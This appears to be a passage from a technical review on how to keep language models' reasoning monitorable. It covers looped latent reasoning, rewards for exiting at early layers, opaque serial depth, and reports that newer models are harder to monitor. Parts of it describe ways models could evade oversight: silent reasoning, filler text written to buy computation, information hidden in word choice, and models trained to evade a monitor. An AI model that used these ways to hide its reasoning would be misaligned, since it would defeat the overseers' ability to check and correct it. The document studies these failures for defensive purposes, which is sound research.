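A loss can also specify what a model's intermediate states should contain. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained ordinary language models to replace written reasoning with looped computation, using a method called LOTUS. LOTUS adds 150 empty positions after a question, in six groups of 25. The whole model then processes these positions repeatedly, adding the previous result to the input each time.

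The training data included worked solutions to about 385,000 school mathematics problems. After the last of six loops, the model's output head had to predict the first written step from the first group of positions, the second step from the second group, and so on. A second loss trained the model to give the correct answer. The trained model writes only the answer, without turning the intermediate positions into text.

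The table gives the accuracy of a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 71.5% |
| LOTUS | 70.0% |
| LOTUS, with the step loss applied during each loop | 68.2% |
| LOTUS without the step loss | 63.3% |
| Best earlier method for silent reasoning in the comparison | 62.3% |
| Immediate answer | 38.3% |

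LOTUS nearly matched the accuracy of written reasoning, and its reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for written reasoning. On three other sets of mathematics problems, it did slightly better on average. The loops were essential, since a model trained with two instead of six got only 14.6% right. If a solution has more steps than the model's six groups, the model has to write out the rest.

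LOTUS shows that training hidden states to make readable predictions can strengthen silent reasoning. It lets a model skip writing text that an overseer could read, and each loop lengthens the chain of unwritten steps. But LOTUS sends gradients through all its loops, so it is not evidence about gradient isolation. The step loss also worked slightly better after the last loop than during each one, which suggests that the written steps helped more than frequent scoring did.

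In return, the hidden states become much easier to decode. When Fan and colleagues applied the output head to the 150 positions on new problems, its top prediction matched the token in the reference solution 70.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% without the step loss. The states also contained traces of other valid solutions. For problems with a second correct method, 64.0% of the numbers that appeared only in that method were among the top five predictions at some position.

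Like probe results, these figures do not show that the model uses the readable part to reach its answer. The method also needs written steps to train on. Developers have those for school mathematics, but not for reasoning that a model has learned to keep out of its text.

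## Rewarding a model for stopping at an early layer

*A Transformer Architecture Alteration to Incentivise Externalised Reasoning* (Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewarding a model for running fewer layers per token, in the hope that it will write down the steps it can no longer compute silently. This is the opposite of LOTUS's aim. The method is meant to help overseers, whereas Meta built *LayerSkip* to save computation.

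The argument is that a model has spare layers on easy tokens and can use them to prepare for later tokens. Stopping early leaves fewer layers for this preparation. This limits the model's capacity for hidden planning, whereas gradient isolation removes part of the incentive for it. Gradients from errors on later tokens can still flow back through attention and train the layers that ran before the exit.

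### How a token exits

Every fifth layer has an exit head, which turns the vector at that layer into a probability of stopping there. The model then stops at random with that probability. If it stops, the vector passes unchanged through the remaining layers, and the usual output matrix turns it into a prediction.

Later tokens still need to attend to this position in the upper layers, so the model computes those layers' keys and values for this position from the frozen vector. Anything computed there before the position stopped remains available to later tokens.

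### Learning when stopping does little harm

In the first stage of training, the model learns to imitate its own full-depth version. Pavlova and colleagues apply the output matrix at each exit layer k and measure how far the resulting prediction is from the final one. Their measure is the KL divergence, D⁽ᵏ⁾, which is zero when the two predictions match. They convert it into a target probability of stopping at layer k, given that the model has got that far:

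$$s_k=2\left(1-\sigma\left(c\,D^{(k)}\right)\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as its input grows from zero. The constant c, which they call the KL factor, sets how strict the rule is. The overall probability of exiting at layer k is then

$$p(k)=s_k\prod_{j<k}(1-s_j)$$

and the last layer takes whatever probability is left. With c = 1, a layer whose prediction is 3 nats away from the final one gets a 9% chance of stopping. With c = 0.25, it gets 64%.

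Training adjusts the exit heads and LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the existing weights. The loss has one term for matching the full model's token predictions and another for matching exit layers drawn from p(k).

The researchers tried five values of c on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 28 layers. GPT-5 scored the coherence of its answers to 50 GSM8K questions. The last column follows from the two before it:

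| KL factor | Coherence (out of 10) | Tokens that exit early | Layers saved on average | Layers skipped per early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 59% | 22.4% | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 49% | 8.1% | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 7.5 | 47% | 6.4% | 3.8 |
| 2.0 | 8.4 | 43% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| 4.0 | 8.5 | 37% | 4.6% | 3.5 |
| Original model | 8.9 | 0% | 0% | – |

Pavlova and colleagues chose a factor of 1.0 for their later work. At that setting, almost half the tokens exited early, but mostly between layers 20 and 25, so they skipped little of the network. The only setting that skipped a large part of the network produced output that was close to nonsense.

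### Paying for earlier exits

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model's choices now include whether to stop at each exit layer as well as which token to write, and training makes the choices in better-rewarded answers more likely. The reward is

$$R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\cdot(\text{average exit layer})-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{base model})$$

The first term rewards correct answers, the second penalises depth, and the third keeps the model's choice of words close to the original model's. The researchers describe λ as a setting that a developer could raise where oversight matters most and lower where performance matters most. A developer could also shift the exit probabilities after training, although the researchers did not try this.

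They tested the reward on Qwen3-4B with questions about what characters in a story know and believe. Over five runs, with 60 prompts at each checkpoint, the average share of layers used per token fell from 98% to about 95%, and to 90% in some runs. Accuracy rose from 47% after the first stage to between 55% and 60%, above the original model's accuracy. Coherence held steady, slightly below the original model's.

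The accuracy gain doesn't show that stopping early helps a model reason. The reward also favoured correct answers, which could raise accuracy by itself, and the researchers report no comparison run without the depth penalty. With only 60 prompts, each accuracy figure also has a standard error of about six percentage points.

The reduction is also small. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so a drop to 95% removes about two. The model mostly learned to leave out its last layer, and it stopped sooner on some very predictable tokens, such as "-talk" in "walkie-talkie". Pavlova and colleagues do not discuss whether the written reasoning became longer or included steps that the model had previously left out. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether it was easier to monitor.

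### Why not use a smaller model?

A simpler way to limit hidden computation is to use a model with fewer layers and let it write more. The researchers argued against this in an earlier post, *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* (Viswanathan, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025), because training a small model to match a larger one would take far more computation. The small model would need a great deal of reinforcement learning, which they say improves ability much less efficiently than pretraining does.

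Their tentative explanation is that some steps, such as recalling a fact, are much more efficient inside a forward pass than in writing, and that written reasoning improves accuracy less on such tasks. Developers also often limit the length of answers during reinforcement learning, which puts a model that must write everything down at a disadvantage. An adaptive model could use its full depth for tokens that require it and stop early elsewhere. They answer the objection that hard tokens still use every layer by saying that this is the purpose of the design.

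Three weeks later, OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Its researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about 100, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same problems. They measured how well a monitor could predict facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match the ability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, it needed more computation for each answer and was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax".

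OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was far from the trend. The comparison also does not affect the argument about training costs, because it concerns the cost of running a model. But it measures monitorability, so there is direct evidence for the small-model approach, though not yet for early exits.

### What the skipped layers were doing

Early exits can limit preparation for later tokens only if the skipped layers do such preparation. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at every token up to a certain point and measured how much the computation changed at later tokens.

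Skipping a layer in the first half of the network had a large effect on later tokens. Skipping one in the second half had hardly any, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers still mattered for the current prediction, however. The pattern was weaker in the Qwen3 models. Exiting in the last quarter of a network may therefore remove work on the current token but leave most of the pre-caching in place.

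Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, studied the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Pavlova and colleagues calibrated. On GSM8K, at around layer 16, its layers changed from mostly erasing and replacing features to mostly strengthening existing ones. That is well before the exits at layers 20 to 25. Two other measures gave very different depths, layers 1 and 23, and Hu and colleagues warn that such measures are somewhat unstable. If layer 16 is roughly right, exits would have to come much earlier to interfere with how the model builds new features. In the calibration experiment, the exits near that depth ruined the model's coherence.

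Information about a model's final answer also seems to be available before a late exit. Xu and colleagues trained a 28-layer model, found that their probe worked best between the middle and the last layer, and chose layer 21 for their analysis. A token that stopped at layer 25 would already have passed through layer 21.

There is some evidence on the other side. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) examined two language models as they wrote random samples separated by commas. At the samples themselves, the early and middle layers mainly represented the current token, and information about later tokens appeared in the later layers, where an early exit could cut it off. At the commas, however, this information appeared from the early layers onwards. A comma in a list is easy to predict, so the model would be likely to exit there, but the exit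 would come too late to cut off the information. These results show what the activations contain, but not whether the models use it.

Qwen3-4B is also a poor model for testing whether the reward suppresses planning, because it already does little planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen found only the beginnings of a planning mechanism in it. Features for the upcoming word were often missing when the model chose the wrong article, and strengthening them improved its choices. Even the larger Qwen3 models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets.

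The method might save more computation in larger models, which Wei and colleagues found better suited to early exits. Without extra training, their best-case rule could skip only 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's layers on MMLU and 0.6% on GSM8K. They also found less potential in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. This makes the 2025 post's suggestion that the method would work on all architectures less certain.

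### What the reward still allows

The penalty applies to the average depth over a whole answer, so running many layers at a few tokens adds little to it. In an answer of T tokens, running n extra layers at one token raises the average by n/T and the penalty by λn/T. With λ at 1.5, the value used for Qwen3-4B, ten extra layers at one token in a 1,000-token answer add 0.015 to the penalty. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, those layers increase the expected reward, net of the penalty, whenever they raise the chance of success by more than 1.5 percentage points. A hidden plan that greatly improved the result would easily outweigh its penalty, and the longest chain of unwritten steps would stay as long as before.

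The average number of layers per token can also fall even if no important token uses fewer layers. Suppose an answer has 100 hard tokens that use all 36 layers and 100 easy ones that stop at layer 30. The average is 33. Adding 200 more easy tokens lowers it to 31.5, and each of them adds 30 layers of computation that the model can use at later tokens. The third term of the reward discourages strange text, but it would do less to prevent fluent restatements of the question.

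The researchers raised a similar concern in the 2025 post, warning that a model might learn to write filler that looks like reasoning to gain computing time, while the early layers had already made the decision. Boppana and colleagues observed something close to this in ordinary reasoning models, whose activations often revealed the final answer to an MMLU question long before the text did. Text written after a decision may be easy to predict, in which case the exit reward would favour it.

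The researchers propose testing whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by replacing tokens in that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if the experimenter changes a written subtotal from 12 to 15, a model that relies on its text should give a different total. They also planned to run existing tests of monitorability and to check whether early exits learned on one task carry over to others. The March 2026 paper left evaluating faithfulness for future work, and the researchers do not appear to have published results since.

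Passing the replacement test would not be enough for an overseer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski et al., 2026) studied problems that models could almost never solve without written reasoning. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using a patient's records. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand new answers. If a model gives the right diagnosis in 50% of answers when the records include the patient's sex and in 40% when they don't, the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers.

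By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a record entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The written reasoning almost never gave either as a reason. Bürger and colleagues then took reasoning the model had written without one of these facts and added the fact to the prompt only after the model had settled on an answer. Adding it this late had 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence therefore came from changing the reasoning as the model wrote it, but a monitor reading the text would still have missed it.

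The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work better when a model has to devote many consecutive forward passes to what is being monitored. An exit reward might help if it forced the model to write out a long plan, but it would do less about a bias that slightly shifts many steps.

At least one leading developer, OpenAI, has moved towards more hidden depth. Its GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running layers repeatedly. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that monitoring written reasoning works substantially less well for Astra than for Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater capabilities rather than to its recurrent design. If that is right, limiting the number of layers per token would address only part of the problem.

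## Whether layer-local training makes a model easier to monitor

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Layer-local training might improve monitorability by reducing the reasoning a model does without writing it down, or by making its activations readable enough to serve as evidence. Nobody appears to have tested the monitorability of a model trained this way, but researchers can calculate from a model's design how long a chain of computation it could run without writing any of it down.

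### Counting the steps between readable points

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, show how to calculate opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. Counting layers would be simpler, but it is unclear what should count as a layer in an unfamiliar design. They instead break a network down into elementary operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest chain counts:

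$$\text{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\text{length}(P)$$

Here C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function f as the network, and P is a path through it. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table would count as a shallow circuit. To calculate opaque depth, the researchers mark some points in the circuit as readable, normally the input and output tokens, and measure only the paths between them. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds.

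They illustrate the count with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add the results | Apply ReLU | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

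The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, so making a network wider adds much less depth than adding layers does.

For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers, the bound is

$$11{,}322+20\log_2 T$$

where T is the number of tokens. The second term comes from the ten layers that attend to the whole text. At the model's maximum of about 128,000 tokens, the bound is 11,662. These are not 11,662 steps of reasoning, since most of them only add up long lists of numbers.

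The measure is relevant to planning because, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot solve some problems that can be solved reasonably fast step by step. One of these is planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. A language model with little opaque depth should therefore have to write down part of a sufficiently long plan.

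A layer-local objective changes a network's weights but not the operations the finished model performs, so it can lower the opaque depth only if it makes a middle layer's state readable. If the output of every layer counted as readable, the longest opaque path in Gemma 3 27B would shrink from 11,662 steps to about 220, based on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figures for single layers.

### What counts as a readable step

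Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide whether an overseer understands a step. One is to test whether the overseer can use the step to answer questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether the model relied on a hint. A stricter version looks for questions that the overseer gets wrong even though the step is known to contain the answer.

The other way to judge whether a step is readable is to look at how training shaped it. A step is likely to be readable if training directly optimised it to imitate human writing or to look good to people, and if other incentives were weak. The written reasoning of a model with ordinary instruction tuning meets both conditions. Reinforcement learning for reasoning makes the text less likely to be readable, because it also rewards the text for helping the model solve problems. Ordinary activations fail this test because training doesn't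 optimise them towards natural language. The researchers acknowledge that either test takes a good deal of judgement.

Redwood Research wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training a model. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable only if it meets these requirements:

- Pretraining has taught the model to imitate human-made material, such as text or code, at that step.
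- The step can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few special ones with a clear meaning.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.
- No gradient from later in the computation passes back through the step.

Sampled text meets the last requirement because gradients stop where the model draws a token.

Sheffield and colleagues' standard is stricter about the form of a step. For example, some experimental models take in a blend of several likely tokens instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still call the blend readable, but Sheffield and colleagues would not, because such blends don't appear in pretraining. Their standard is more lenient about later changes. Written reasoning still counts as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, since a developer could not have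 known before training that this would happen.

The two groups' depth figures are not interchangeable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490. The limit is 1,954 according to Sheffield and colleagues, who count any operation on two numbers as a single step.

### Applying the standards to a supervised layer

Neither paper considers layer-local training, so the conclusions that follow are inferences from their rules.

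Deep supervision trains a middle layer's head to imitate human text, which makes the head's guess readable. But the next layer receives the vector that the head reads, not the guess, and the losses of all the later layers have also shaped that vector. In *LayerSkip*, the final loss had more weight than layer 16's own, so the incentive from outside the layer was substantial. The gradients passing back through the layer also break Sheffield and colleagues' rule.

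Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss a close parallel in text diffusion models, which write a passage by revising many tokens at once over several rounds. Training usually applies one round to a corrupted text and scores the result, so each draft should resemble ordinary language. If training ran several rounds before scoring the text, it would also reward early drafts for helping later rounds. Deep supervision scores every draft but has the same problem.

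Gradient isolation removes this objection because only losses within an isolated block shape the vector that leaves it, much as only losses from the same round shape a diffusion model's draft in single-round training. In this one respect, the vector has an advantage over the written reasoning of a model that reinforcement learning has rewarded for correct answers.

The remaining problem is the vector that crosses the boundary, with perhaps thousands of numbers for each token. Sheffield and colleagues' rule excludes it because it isn't a token from the model's vocabulary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' training test is more open to argument, since they would accept a state trained solely to match the vectors of tokens, provided that those vectors had themselves come only from human-written text. A next-token loss is a much weaker constraint. The head must be able to extract a good guess from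 the vector, but the rest of the vector can hold information that the guess doesn't show, such as the opponent's expected reply in the chess example. An overseer with only the guess would then fail the question test.

So neither deep supervision nor gradient isolation lowers the measured depth, and the bound for Gemma 3 27B would still be 11,662. Rewarding early exits doesn't lower it either, because a single token that uses every layer keeps the maximum unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure to track.

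A block boundary would meet both standards if the lower block sampled a token at each position and passed on nothing else. Most of the lower block's computation would then be wasted, because a single token carries so little information. The result would be closer to two small models exchanging text than to one large model.

### Testing a state that is not text

A continuous state may still be readable in practice. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, tested this on a Google text diffusion model. Between rounds, DiffusionGemma passes on its current draft and one vector per position. Each vector is an average of the vectors of possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token.

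DiffusionGemma has up to 28.6 times the opaque depth of the ordinary Gemma 4 model it is based on (608,016 steps against 21,235) if these blends are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable. The higher figure assumes 48 rounds, whereas the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

The researchers limited each blend to a few tokens to find out which figure was more appropriate. The model matched the original's performance on coding, mathematics and science tests when they kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%. Most tokens that passed a probability threshold were the final word at that position, a similar word or a word that ended up nearby. In separate tests, DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

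Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on how Google designed and trained this model, and that a lot of reinforcement learning could make the vectors less readable. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high opaque depth. They doubt that interpreting internal states can fully replace written reasoning, especially in larger models.

Researchers could run a similar test on a layer with its own prediction loss by replacing its state with a blend of its eight most likely next tokens and passing that blend to the layers above. If the model still worked, the upper layers would need little beyond this readable prediction. The upper layers should also receive the original tokens, as each round of DiffusionGemma receives the current draft. Otherwise, the model might fail only because a next-token prediction contains little information about the preceding text.

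Even a fully readable state shows only one moment of a model's computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". An overseer can see that the answer changed but not why. The same would be true of a supervised network whose guess changed between two layers. Written reasoning is more informative because it often includes the reasons for a change as well.

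### Designs that do change the depth

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues estimate the depth as

$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 2,624. Doubling the length of the vectors raises it to 2,752, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 5,248.

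Changing what passes between steps can have much larger effects. The last row of the table is an inference, and the other rows follow the two papers.

| Design or training method | Effect on opaque depth |
|---|---|
| Writing more reasoning in ordinary text | None beyond the small effect of a longer text |
| Running the whole network k times before each token | Multiplies it by about k |
| Feeding the last hidden vector back in as the next "thought", n times | Multiplies it by about n |
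| Storing unreadable memories and building on them later | No fixed limit |
| Training a model to do several written steps in one forward pass | None |
| Deep supervision, gradient isolation or a reward for early exits | None |

By this measure, the six loops that LOTUS runs without writing a token multiply its opaque depth by about six. Its states are fairly easy to decode, but they don't meet Sheffield and colleagues' standard because gradients pass through all of them. If the model instead wrote a token between loops and carried nothing else forward, its opaque depth would stay at that of one forward pass.

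A developer could double a network's depth immediately by running it twice. Ordinary scaling increases depth much more slowly. In open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. Sheffield and colleagues expect it to double only every three or four years if past trends in computing power continue.

### Could training help without changing the depth?

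Opaque depth measures how much silent computation a network can do, but not how strongly training encourages it. A layer-local objective might therefore reduce hidden planning even though the bound on silent computation stays the same.

Other training methods show that this is possible in principle. Training a model to skip its written steps and compute them in one forward pass makes it harder to oversee, even though the network is no deeper. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues (2026) aim for the opposite effect by rewarding a model for writing reasoning that is informative about its own output, without using a monitor or labelled examples. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for instance because training had compressed it or taught the model to evade a monitor.

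However, that reward acts directly on the written reasoning. Gradient isolation changes what layers learn to compute for one another, and it doesn't reward a model for writing more. A model that lost some ability to plan silently might write out its plans, or it might just plan less well.

The two approaches also offer different kinds of assurance. A developer can calculate the depth before training, and ordinary training will not increase it. But the developer has to measure the effect of an objective in each finished model, and later end-to-end training could reverse that effect.

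Depth is also an imperfect guide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth is unusually high partly because each layer repeats a simple normalisation many times on just 16 numbers. Sheffield and colleagues see no danger in this calculation and regard its contribution as a flaw in their measure. Leaving out the normalisation shortens the longest path by 25%.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

The question has become more pressing because leading models are getting harder to oversee. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

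One of these properties is the need to write out hard reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that models tested earlier solved this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

Greater depth probably doesn't explain all of the drop in monitorability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. They find it plausible that the added depth contributed significantly to the drop.

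Better pretraining also seems to help make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two proxies for monitorability, which are how well a model reasons without writing anything down and how well it can control what its written reasoning reveals. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control. Some architecture changes improve unwritten reasoning, as does lower perplexity after pretraining (perplexity is e raised to the prediction loss in nats). OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

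draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity after pretraining tend to reason better without writing. This matters for layer-local training because it raises perplexity, from about 11.2 to 11.9 in the best four-block version of Moon and colleagues' larger model. An isolated model might therefore reason less well in silence simply because it is a weaker model.

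### Tests that researchers could run

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare an isolated model with an ordinary one trained on less text, so that both had the same prediction loss. Both models would answer problems that require a known number of steps, without writing the steps down. If the isolated model did worse, isolation would be suppressing hidden computation by more than its effect on prediction loss explains. Small models would be enough if the problems were simple enough for the ordinary one to solve some.

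Most existing monitorability tests need a model that reasons in writing. They come in three kinds:

- Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask a monitor to tell from the written reasoning whether the change was present.
- Process tests ask the monitor which steps the model used to reach a correct answer.
- Outcome tests ask it to predict some property of the final response.

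*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's tests, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and the scoring code in April. Outside researchers could use them to test a locally trained model, but they would first have to train one that is larger than Moon and colleagues' and can reason in writing.

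Researchers could use such a model to test directly whether supervised layers help an overseer. One monitor would see only the written reasoning, and another would also see each layer's guesses. The difference in their scores would measure how much those guesses add. Researchers should run the same test on an ordinary model, because the logit lens may already reveal something in its middle layers. A smaller ordinary model that reasons at greater length would also be a useful comparison, since OpenAI found that such models were easier to monitor.

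If isolation did lead a model to write more, researchers would also need to check that the text meant what it seemed to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a test in which someone rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning and sees whether the model still performs as well. A drop in performance could mean that the model had stored information in its choice of words, or just that the new wording was unfamiliar. To address the second possibility, an earlier version of this test began with a little fine-tuning on both the original and the reworded text.
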